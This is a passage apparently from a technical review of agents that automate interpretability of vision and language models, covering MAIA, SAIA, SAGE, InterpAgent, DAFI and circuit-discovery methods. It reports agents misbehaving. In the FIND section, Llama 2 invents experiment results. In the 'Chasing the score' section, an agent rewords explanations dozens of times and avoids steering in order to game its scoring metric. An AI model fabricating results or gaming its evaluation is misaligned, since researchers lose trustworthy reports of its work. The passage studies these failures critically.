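On entities, an agent that was free to test any word did far worse than the same model with ten words that it had not chosen. Two of the ten were related to the function and eight were not, so the model always saw what a strong response looked like. The agent had to find one for itself. If a share p of the words it might try activates the function, and it tries n words at random, then

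chance of no strong response = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 25 words, as in the road transport run, the chance that none of them activates the function is 7% if one word in ten does, but 78% if only one in a hundred does. GPT-4 averaged about four rounds per function. It tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", even though its instructions encouraged it to try obscure and abstract words from many categories. Those simple words reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to the *New York Times*.

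Once the agent had a good start, its own experiments raised the GPT-4 score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92 but left the score on entities unchanged. This is probably because two related words are enough to identify a concept, at least well enough to pick one example out of three, while identifying a rule takes more input-output pairs.

The exemplars came from lists that people had written for each known concept. Nobody has such a list for an unexplained component, so the practical substitute is to start by searching a large dataset for inputs that activate it strongly. This works only if the dataset contains such inputs.

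Schwettmann and colleagues found that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Weaker models could hardly do the task. Llama 2 often skipped the experiment and made up the results. When asked about a function that responded to journalism, it invented scores of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "tree", then concluded that the function responded to physical objects. Anyone who builds an agent should therefore keep its record of results separate from what the model writes, and fill that record only with output from code that has run.

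### The design of MAIA

The same MIT group applied these lessons to real networks in MAIA, an agent it introduced in 2024 to explain neurons in vision models. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Rott Shaham and colleagues divided the software into a System class, which gives access to the network under study, and a Tools class, which contains the experiments. The agent receives the documentation for both, along with a task such as describing one neuron. This design is useful to copy because a researcher can change the network, the tools or the task without changing the rest.

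The System class lets the agent name a model, a layer and a neuron, then call one function on any list of images. For each image, the function returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region where the neuron is most active. To look for biases in a classifier, Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced the neuron with the score for a whole image class and changed the instructions.

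The Tools class covers the tests that a human researcher would want:

- **Exemplars.** One function returns the neuron's exemplars from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. MAIA often begins here, which spares it the blind search that held back the agent in FIND.
- **Image generation.** The agent writes a prompt, and Stable Diffusion produces the picture. This allows tests on scenes that are missing from the dataset.
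- **Image editing.** The agent describes a scene and a change to it. The tool generates the scene, edits it with a model called InstructPix2Pix, and returns both versions.
- **Description by a fresh model.** A new instance of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, describes the active regions or summarises what several images have in common. An agent that expects bowties may see one in any dark patch below a chin, and the new instance has no such expectation.
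- **Experiment log.** The agent saves the activations, images and notes that it wants to keep. Later experiments can't use anything it leaves out.

In each round, the agent writes a short Python program that combines these tools, instead of calling them one at a time from a menu. The surrounding software runs the program and returns the numbers and pictures. This lets the agent devise its own experiments, such as one that places the same object in ten settings, or one that generates images, measures the activations and has a fresh model describe the results.

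MAIA still can't run every kind of experiment that researchers ran on GPT-2 small. Its System class lets it change a neuron's input and read the activation, but has no function for ablating the neuron or patching in another value. MAIA's labels therefore describe what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the model's output.

The agent's instructions matter as much as its tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell the agent to write down several hypotheses at once, some general and some very specific, and to test them all. It should repeat any experiment with unclear results and continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. Then it gives a full description and a short label, joining the concepts with "OR" if the neuron responds to more than one.

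### One neuron, test by test

In one published run, MAIA tested whether a neuron responds to bowties. It generated images of a bowtie on a pet and on a child to see whether the neuron responded in both contexts.

An edit can then test whether the bowtie itself is needed. A program for this, written with MAIA's tools, could look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    scenes = ["a dog in a red bowtie", "a child in a red bowtie"]
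    edits = ["replace the bowtie with a bandana",
             "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(scenes, edits)
    activations, maps = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(maps, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, maps, titles, notes)
```

It produces four images, for which three possible hypotheses make different predictions:

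| Image | Bowties | Anything tied around the neck | Pets in costume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with bowtie | High | High | High |
| Same dog with bandana | Low | High | High |
| Child with bowtie | High | High | Low |
| Same child with plain shirt | Low | Low | Low |

The image of the dog with the bowtie can't distinguish the hypotheses by itself, since all three predict a high activation. The bandana image separates "bowties" from the other two, and the child with the bowtie rules "pets in costume" in or out. If the neuron is active on all four images, none of the three hypotheses is right and the agent needs a new one. If it is active only on the dog with the bowtie, the neuron may respond to a combination, such as bowties on animals, and the next experiment should vary the animal.

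### How good the descriptions were

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They compared it with MILAN, which labels exemplars in one shot, and with eight interpretability researchers, who described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. The researchers needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

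Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the comparison tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that fit it and seven neutral ones. Another instance of GPT-4 then chose, from the whole pool, the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it worst. If a description is good, images made from its best-fitting prompts should activate the neuron strongly, and images made from its worst-fitting prompts should not.

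MAIA beat MILAN on average in all three models, but most of the gain came from the later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, images matched to MAIA's descriptions produced a mean activation of 7.10, against 1.74 for poorly matched ones. The figures were 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN, and 7.89 and 1.99 for the researchers. One block earlier, MAIA's figures (1.28 and 0.70) were almost the same as MILAN's (1.28 and 0.72). The researchers got 2.59 and 0.58 in that block with the same tools as MAIA, so the tools can't have been what limited MAIA there.

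This method ranks descriptions but doesn't measure how good each one is. The test images all come from the competing descriptions, so if they all omit one of a neuron's concepts, the images won't reveal the omission.

To compare descriptions with a known answer, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from a program that finds named objects in pictures. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments, or to one only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better:

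- They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time.
- They preferred MAIA to the human experts 53% of the time.
- They preferred the experts to MILAN 83% of the time.

The experts described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, and ten judges made each comparison. In a sample that small, 53% is a tie. The test also used simple concepts that the object-finding program could detect reliably. It included nothing like the real neurons that respond to edges, or to the spoke pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

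Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA with fewer tools. It did worse with only exemplars or only generated images than with both, which agrees with the result on relations in FIND. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, raised the activation on well-matched images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but lowered it slightly for DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88.

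### A less favourable test

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), who were outside the MIT group, tested MAIA with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V. They randomly chose 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers and paid people to mark which images contained the concept in each explanation. They scored each explanation by the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations, estimated over the whole ImageNet validation set to cover both weak and strong activations.

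MAIA averaged 0.12. CLIP-Dissect, which picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, averaged 0.16. Linear Explanations, which also uses a fixed list but fits it to the full range of activations, averaged 0.19. Two of the researchers had invented both CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and a model that Linear Explanations uses to recognise concepts also helped to select the test images and combine the ratings. When the researchers left that model out of the ratings, all the scores fell but Linear Explanations stayed ahead.

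Oikarinen and colleagues give two likely reasons for MAIA's result. MAIA focuses on strong activations, which makes its explanations too specific, and its quality varies more from neuron to neuron. The first problem comes partly from the instructions, which ask for the concepts that *maximally* activate a neuron. A researcher who wants to know what a neuron does on ordinary images should ask a different question and show the agent weaker activations. MILAN did worse than MAIA on both classifiers in a preliminary automated test, so experiments still had an advantage over one-shot labels of the same exemplars.

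Cost is a more serious obstacle to scale. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for one classifier and $116 for the other, including reruns for the roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, that got no description the first time. At those prices, a million neurons would cost between $650,000 and $1.2 million. EleutherAI's one-shot procedure could write explanations for a million language model features for about $200.

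### How MAIA went wrong

Several of MAIA's mistakes came from its tools. InstructPix2Pix performed poorly on unusual changes, such as turning a person into a vase, and on changes that depend on where things are in the image. Stable Diffusion sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object. These errors can reverse the agent's conclusion. If the agent asks the editor to remove a bowtie and the editor leaves it in place, a neuron that responds to bowties stays active, and the agent may conclude that bowties don't matter.

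Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the agent to ask for replacements instead of removals, though some edits still failed. A safer design would check every edited image before using it, for instance by asking a fresh model whether the bowtie is gone, and discard the pairs that fail.

MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any of the exemplars had. Based on this one image, it wrote a label that was far too specific, without testing other underwater scenes or checking what else the image contained. The instructions may have contributed, since they tell the agent to revise its hypotheses only when an experiment produces higher activations than before. The agent can therefore easily overlook an image that fails to activate the neuron as expected, even though such a result is often the best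 evidence that a hypothesis is too broad.

MAIA also made the related mistake of drawing conclusions from very few images. Generated pictures of the same scene differ in lighting, pose and background, so with one image per condition, the agent can't tell which difference mattered. Generating several images per condition would help, and takes few resources compared with another round of reasoning by the agent. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA still needed a person to steer it and catch such mistakes, and warned that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that the problem is absent.

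### What later agents kept

Stronger models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so we can't infer from FIND's 48% failure rate how much a current agent would miss. A stronger model should misread or make up fewer results. But it can't find an activating input that neither the dataset nor its own prompts supply, or learn anything from an edit if it doesn't notice that the edit failed. Those problems come from the design, and later groups have mostly kept the loop and worked on its weaknesses.

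*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that works on whole vision models. It has much the same tools as MAIA but, unlike MAIA, can't stop as soon as it has an answer. A separate model instance reads the answer and writes prompts for two sets of images, one that should score high and one that should score low. If the vision model's scores don't separate the two sets clearly enough, SAIA receives the results and starts another round of experiments. It can do this up to ten times, and usually needs two to four rounds.

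In one case, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The check showed that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Checking in this way addresses the underwater mistake, because a label based on one image that happened to score well will usually fail on a new set.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the extra check is the likely cause of any difference. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better, but this alone is weak evidence because SAIA revises its answers using almost the same test. A judge model given the true answers also rated SAIA's descriptions as better. Running ten MAIA-style agents and keeping the best answer still did not match SAIA, so the benefit came from using the failed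 predictions rather than from making more attempts.

The difference was largest for models that depended on two conditions at once. Li and colleagues built five detectors that required both conditions, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to benches that are wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both conditions in four of the five, and the MAIA-style agent in none. In five other detectors, where either condition was enough, SAIA found both in only one, and the MAIA-style agent in none. An agent that has found one sufficient condition can predict high scores correctly and has little reason to look for another. An agent studying a polysemantic neuron faces the same problem, and to avoid it has to search for strong activations that its current explanation does not cover.

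Other groups have applied the loop to language models, where the agent can write test sentences directly, without an image editor that could introduce errors. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, consider several hypotheses at once and test each one on 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies a similar cycle of hypothesis and validation to the parts of a circuit.

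Few of these agents are run on every part of a model. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe a method that makes an image or text classifier rely on a small number of SAE features, and recommend a MAIA-style agent for naming those features. They consider such an agent too expensive for a full SAE but practical for the few dozen features that remain after selection. They also want a person to check the names, which would not be feasible for thousands of features.

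## Explaining language-model features by repeated testing

Agents that study language-model features usually start from a feature's exemplars or its one-shot label and try to improve the explanation by experiment.

### Tests for a single feature

Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with automatic labels, describes feature 5125 in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B as mentions of mechanisms that keep parallel parts of a program from interfering with each other, especially locks. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave this feature to an agent running on GPT-5.

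The simplest test is a predicted positive, a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. The agent tested the feature on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, and it activated on all three, so it isn't specific to one programming language.

A negative is a text that should leave the feature inactive. As in detection scoring, close negatives are more informative than random ones. "He turned the lock on the door" is a good negative because it uses "lock" outside programming. The feature stayed inactive on that sentence and on "Sherlock", which the original label had not ruled out. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, selected close negatives automatically by similarity and found that they falsify explanations more effectively.

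A contrastive pair is a positive and a negative example that differ only in the element the hypothesis names. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Qwen3-4B as English contractions with "n't". "I can't go" and "I won't go" would be a suitable pair for testing this label. The agent found that the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and concluded that it responds only to the end of "can't".

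In a break test, the agent looks for text that contradicts its current explanation, such as a rare spelling or an unusual meaning of a word. Parkhamchuk and Payne combined positives, negatives, contrastive pairs and break tests in one tool, which was the most useful one their agent had.

The agent can also read samples of weaker activations without writing anything. In the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, more than 98% of a feature's activations were outside the top group and looked much noisier than the exemplars. An explanation that fits only the exemplars may therefore miss most of what the feature does.

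All of these tests concern the input. To learn how a feature affects the output, the agent has to steer the model with it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature they had interpreted as representing Spanish language and culture. The model normally continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With steering, it wrote about Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

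Parkhamchuk and Payne's tool searches for a suitable steering strength by comparing the model's predictions with and without steering. The best values were around 2 or 3, and higher ones produced gibberish. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing any steering effect with that of another edit of the same size, since a large enough edit in any direction may change what the model writes.

### Several hypotheses at once

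Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, writes four hypotheses from ten exemplars and tests each one separately. It accepts a hypothesis if the test text activates the feature as predicted, and rejects one that keeps failing. If the result fits only partly, SAGE rewrites the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, SAGE first tries another text to find out why. If several hypotheses survive, the final explanation includes them all, so SAGE can describe a polysemantic feature without reducing it to one phrase.

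Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a model from the explanation, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the best exemplar. Averaged over the twelve layers they tested, SAGE raised this from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, a version of the simulation score computed on unseen texts with high, medium and low activations, rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

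SAGE's larger gain, on the generative test, is less informative than its gain in predictive accuracy. Throughout its run, SAGE writes sentences that should activate the feature, which is nearly the same task as the generative test. That test also doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. If a feature responded to all contractions, the explanation "can't" would still produce sentences that activate it. Predictive accuracy penalises explanations that are too narrow or too broad, and SAGE improves it modestly.

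### Finding a feature to explain

These tests require a feature to test. A researcher who wants "the features for Spanish" could search the feature labels, but would miss any Spanish feature that is mislabeled. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, searches the activations instead. A supervising agent passes requests to two others, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer.

FeatureFinder needs groups of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages. It then works through a fixed statistical procedure:

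1. It records every feature's activation on every prompt, then normalises the values and takes logarithms so that a few huge activations don't dominate.
2. It links each prompt to the 15 others with the most similar activations and clusters the resulting graph.
3. For each feature, it tests whether activations rank higher inside a group than outside it, correcting for the thousands of features tested.
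4. It keeps features with a corrected p-value below 0.001 and a large enough difference between the groups.
5. A judge model screens the remaining candidates for relevance.

The size of the difference is Cohen's d, the gap between the two mean activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean inside − mean outside) / s

FeatureFinder's threshold, a d above 0.3, is lenient, so the judge has to discard nearly all the candidates. It kept 18 of 2,453 for the Romance languages and 6 of 3,394 for the Semitic languages.

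Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the search on the neurons of a small transformer trained on Python code, in which other researchers had found four important neurons by hand. FeatureFinder recovered two of them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual analysis took about a day and the search less than two minutes. One of the missing neurons responds to both single and double quotation marks, but the prompt groups separated the two. A search that compares groups of prompts can find only what differs between the groups it is given.

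### Refining the label of a French feature

Once there is a feature to explain, FeatureExplainer tests each hypothesis by writing 12 predicted positives and 12 matched controls, running them, and computing seven measures. It uses the weakest measures to decide what to change, writes a new hypothesis, and repeats the process for a few rounds.

One feature was labeled "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The exemplars concerned technology, but the label omitted that they were in informal French. All four of the agent's revisions mentioned this. The table compares the original label with the revision that ranked first.

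| Measure | What it captures | Label | Best revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a judge identifies the activating texts | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | How often the judge accepts highlighted tokens as the cause | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Surprisal | How much better activating texts fit than controls, in the judge's ratings | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, made by a model that measures similarity of meaning | 0.52 | 0.59 |
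| Coherence | The judge's overall rating of the fit to the exemplars | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| p-value | Whether positives activate the feature more than controls | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Cohen's d | How much more they activate it | 0.00 | 2.53 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). FeatureExplainer ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks, so a lower average is better. The best revision averaged 1.92, and the label averaged 4.07.

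The link to French is convincing, but the ranking of the four revisions is not. The revisions are near paraphrases, yet their Cohen's d values were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72, where the negative value means that the controls activated the feature more than the positives did. Cohen's d depends only on activations, so a hypothesis's wording can affect it only through the test texts, and 12 positive and 12 control texts were evidently too few for a stable result.

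Another weakness of the fuzzing measure is that a hypothesis vague enough to fit any token could score well. The measure highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and gives credit when the judge accepts them as the cause of the activation.

All four revisions also kept the technology theme of the original label. Testing the feature on informal French about computers and on informal French about cooking would show whether that theme belongs in the label.

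FeatureExplainer flags a feature as polysemantic and reports two hypotheses if they have different meanings, both have good support, and neither does at least as well as the other on every measure. It did so for a feature with the competing explanations "Coding snippets and equations" (average rank 2.29) and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" (2.57). The revisions all ranked lower, and the best of them was an attempt to merge the two themes into pharmacology and geometry terms with compound or hyphenated forms.

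### Does refinement beat the one-shot label?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran this process with three models and counted how often a refined hypothesis ranked above the one-shot label. They conclude that refined hypotheses consistently outperform one-shot labels.

| Model | Features | Refined hypothesis first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
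| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The appendix to their paper breaks the wins down by round and shows that one label competed with four refined hypotheses. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, the label would come first 20% of the time and one of the refined hypotheses would come first 80% of the time.

With Gemini, the label ranked first for 62 of 300 features, compared with 60 expected by chance. With Claude, it ranked first for 10 of 60, compared with 12 expected by chance; a result that low or lower would occur by chance about a third of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the label ranked first nearly twice as often as expected by chance, while each refined hypothesis ranked first only about 16% of the time on average, so the model's typical revision was worse than its first attempt on this comparison.

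The 20% benchmark is only approximate, though, because refined hypotheses may resemble each other, as the French ones did, and then they tend to do well or badly together. If all four revisions were identical, there would be only two distinct hypotheses, and an equally good label would win half the time. If Gemini's four revisions were usually that similar, its 79.2% would be a real improvement. But the win rates are also consistent with four independent attempts that are no better than the label.

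A head-to-head comparison would test the original label against only the final revision, on new test texts, with 50% as the break-even point. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no such comparison. Their result shows that the best of five candidates usually ranks above the first, but four more one-shot attempts might have achieved the same. There is stronger evidence in vision that learning from failed tests helps, since SAIA did better there than the best of ten separate runs.

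### An agent against Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne made the direct comparison that InterpAgent lacks. They built their agent to fix the faults they had found in 19 of 50 Delphi explanations, and ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent could run all the tests described above, look up which output tokens a feature promotes, and score its own explanations.

The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. Delphi had said that feature 6 responds to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. The agent also found the paragraph-break pattern in feature 20 that Delphi had missed.

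Parkhamchuk and Payne then scored explanations from three sources for 27 features. The human explanations came from interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the model.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
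| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Delphi and the agent effectively tied, with 13 wins each, and the experiments did not improve the average score. One explanation is that the agent was weak, and its transcripts contain plenty of evidence of this. It sometimes found the right explanation halfway through a run and then refined it into a worse one. It also kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. Runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and early findings got lost. Parkhamchuk and Payne added a tool for saving observations and recalling them before the final answer, which consistently helped. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

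The experts probably did so much worse than both automated methods because the scoring penalizes careful explanations. A weak agent can't explain that gap. The clearest case is Feature 1, where Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation scored 59%, although they had found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and had specified which word in each phrase activates it.

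If the experts are right, their explanation fits every text that Delphi's does, plus a few more, so it shouldn't cause a careful judge to miss activating texts. But it gives "so" and "to" as the activating words, and a judge that overlooks the rest of the phrase will find them almost everywhere. The judge was again Claude Haiku 4.5, and rescoring the explanations with a stronger judge would show how much of the gap comes from such misreading.

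Feature 7's scores also suggest that the judge misread the explanation. The experts explained the feature as grammatical words in nonstandard uses, which held up in their manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A useless explanation should score about 50%, so the judge must have been systematically wrong, either because it misapplied the explanation or because the experts had reversed the pattern.

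In Paulo and colleagues' study, people had scored about as well as the explainer model, but they hadn't written their explanations to cover edge cases and effects on the output. This fits the idea that the extra detail lowers scores, whoever writes it, but the evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different features and judges.

Parkhamchuk and Payne propose a third possibility, that the features themselves limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence explanation. For features with at least half of their activation on a single token, the best explanation scored 91.6% on average. For those with under a tenth, the best explanation averaged only 76.7%, and the agent and Delphi both scored close to that.

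The other results don't show that the methods had reached a limit, though some features surely are harder to describe. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so higher scores were possible. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) also found room for improvement on difficult features. Their agents, which test new sequences and revise their explanations, predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods did. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The researchers suggest that many features only look uninterpretable because people and models have tried to explain them in a single attempt.

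### Chasing the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could check its score during a run, which changed how it behaved. On feature 7, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its explanation 45 times without running another experiment. The rephrasing raised its score by 2%.

The agent also rarely used steering. Parkhamchuk and Payne had included it specifically for features best explained by their effect on the output, which made up about 15% of those they examined. But detection and fuzzing test only what activates a feature, so nothing the agent learned from steering could raise its score, and a correct explanation could even lower it. For feature 11, the experts' explanation named an effect on the output that Delphi's had missed, but it scored 55% on detection, about 30 points lower than Delphi's.

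The researchers' own changes had a similar effect. As they revised the agent's instructions to improve the scores, its explanations became more like Delphi's, and the two methods' scores ended up closely correlated across features (r = 0.81). Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried converged on gaming the scoring method.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to raise an explanation's score. Their system first splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, which helps with polysemantic neurons. For each meaning, a language model reads the previous explanations with their scores and proposes eight new versions. The system keeps the best and repeats the process up to five times. The correlation between predicted and real activations rises by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested.

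In this refinement stage, the model receives only earlier explanations and their scores, with no new evidence about the neuron. In the paper's worked example, one explanation began as the "#" symbol appearing in Python code comments and ended as the "#" character marking the start of a comment in Python code, which is more or less the same pattern. Some rewording does make an explanation more accurate, but a researcher can't tell from a higher score whether the new explanation captures more about the neuron or uses a phrase that suits the simulator.

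### Describing both the input and the output

An agent that optimises its score will neglect whatever the score leaves out, so one remedy is to score the output as well. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with DAFI, an agent that must write three explanations of each SAE feature: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on tourism. When DAFI amplifies it, the model becomes more likely to name destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The first two explanations of the feature are "tourism", which describes only its input, and "place names", which describes only its output. The third, which Liu, Li and colleagues call the functional interpretation, is that the feature turns a mention of tourism into a tendency to name specific destinations.

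Each explanation has its own score. For the input, a model writes texts that should activate the feature and close negatives that shouldn't. Coverage A is the share of the positives that do activate it, and boundary rejection B is the share of the negatives that don't:

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

A description that is far too broad can't do well on this, since its positives will often fail. For the output, DAFI amplifies the feature on texts that activate it and records which tokens' logits rise and fall. A judge then picks out the tokens that fit the description:

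output score = (matching rises − matching falls) / all rises

Suppose the logits rise by 10 in total, and the description fits tokens that account for 7 of this. If it also fits tokens whose logits fell by a total of 1, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. The subtraction was added because the first version of the score gave descriptions credit for covering the ten most promoted tokens, so a description could score well by being vague enough to cover all ten.

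A judge model also rates the functional interpretation from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. To pass, an explanation must score at least 0.8 for both A and B, 0.5 for the output and 4 for the connection. DAFI runs for up to ten rounds. When one part fails, it changes only that part and keeps the evidence for the rest, so a poor output description leads to new steering prompts but not to a new search for exemplars.

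DAFI can also find activating inputs without a large corpus. It puts each of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens into a short template and measures the activations. For one feature, no token had any effect by itself, but when DAFI placed "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". This is a practical solution to the blind search that limited the agent in FIND, at least for patterns that fit into a few tokens. The input score was 88.5%, slightly lower than the 91.4% DAFI reached when it started from Neuronpedia's exemplars.

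Liu, Li and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on the input side and with Token Change, a one-shot method, on the output side. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same model as DAFI.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Connection (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – |
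| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 |

Claude Code did about as well as DAFI on two of the three scores, but used over 17 times as many tokens. With a limit based on DAFI's usage, Claude Code passed all the criteria for only 2 of 25 features, compared with 19 without the limit.

Across 250 features, 8% of DAFI's initial explanations met all the criteria, compared with 80% after refinement. This overstates the improvement, because DAFI works towards these exact criteria and stops when it meets them. If A and B must reach 0.9 instead of 0.8, refinement still helps, but the pass rate rises only from 6.4% to 49.6%.

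Two checks suggest that DAFI's results weren't just an artifact of its own judge. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87.1% of the original pass decisions on the output and 80.4% of those on the connection. Two of the researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge's decision on the connection for 95.0% and 92.5% of them.

DAFI saves successful repairs as written advice for later features. After it had worked through 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others rose from 58% to 92%, and it needed fewer rounds. The advice also raised all three scores on a different model with different SAEs. Some of the advice may be about satisfying the judge, which was the same throughout.

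Liu, Li and colleagues classified how the input and output explanations were related for the 215 features where both passed. In 29.3% of cases the two had the same meaning, as in a feature that activates on construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7% they had different but related meanings, like tourism and its destinations. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection. One of these features activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

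It can be hard to tell whether two meanings are the same or only related. The researchers count a feature with legal citations as its input and words like "statutes" and "enacted" as its output as a change of meaning, which others might not. The two people who rated 40 features chose the same category for only 70% of them. But even if the true share of differing features is well below 70.7%, an explanation of the input alone will often give a poor idea of how the feature affects the output.

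Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether DAFI's explanations help in choosing features for steering, using 500 features and concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A model read the explanations and scores and selected the features that looked suitable, and a separate judge rated the steered text. Across different numbers of retained features, the steering results were 23.2% better than without selection and 30.5% better than with selection based on a simpler output score.

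## Explaining the parts of a circuit

SAGE, DAFI and similar agents explain one feature at a time. Explaining a circuit requires finding the components that carry out a task and working out what each one contributes. Fixed algorithms have been able to find the components since 2023, but working out their contributions stayed almost entirely manual until 2026, when several groups tried to automate it.

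### Locating the circuit

Conmy and colleagues call their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It needs two sets of prompts, one that calls for the behaviour under study and a corrupted one that doesn't. Removing an edge means patching in its activation from a corrupted prompt. ACDC starts at the output, works back towards the input and tries every edge in turn:

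remove the edge if D(M, C without the edge) − D(M, C) < τ

M is the full model, C is the circuit that remains at that point, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The ACDC algorithm kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less dependable in other tests, and its results varied with the metric, the corrupted prompts and, in one case, the order in which it tried the edges.

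ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all the edges with two forward passes, one normal and one corrupted, and a single backward pass:

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation on an edge and L is the measure of performance. The formula estimates the change in L by multiplying the change in e by the slope of L. The estimate would be exact if L were linear in e. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

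Individual estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. The method still recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, probably because a roughly correct ranking is enough to find a circuit. Syed and colleagues suggest using the method to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

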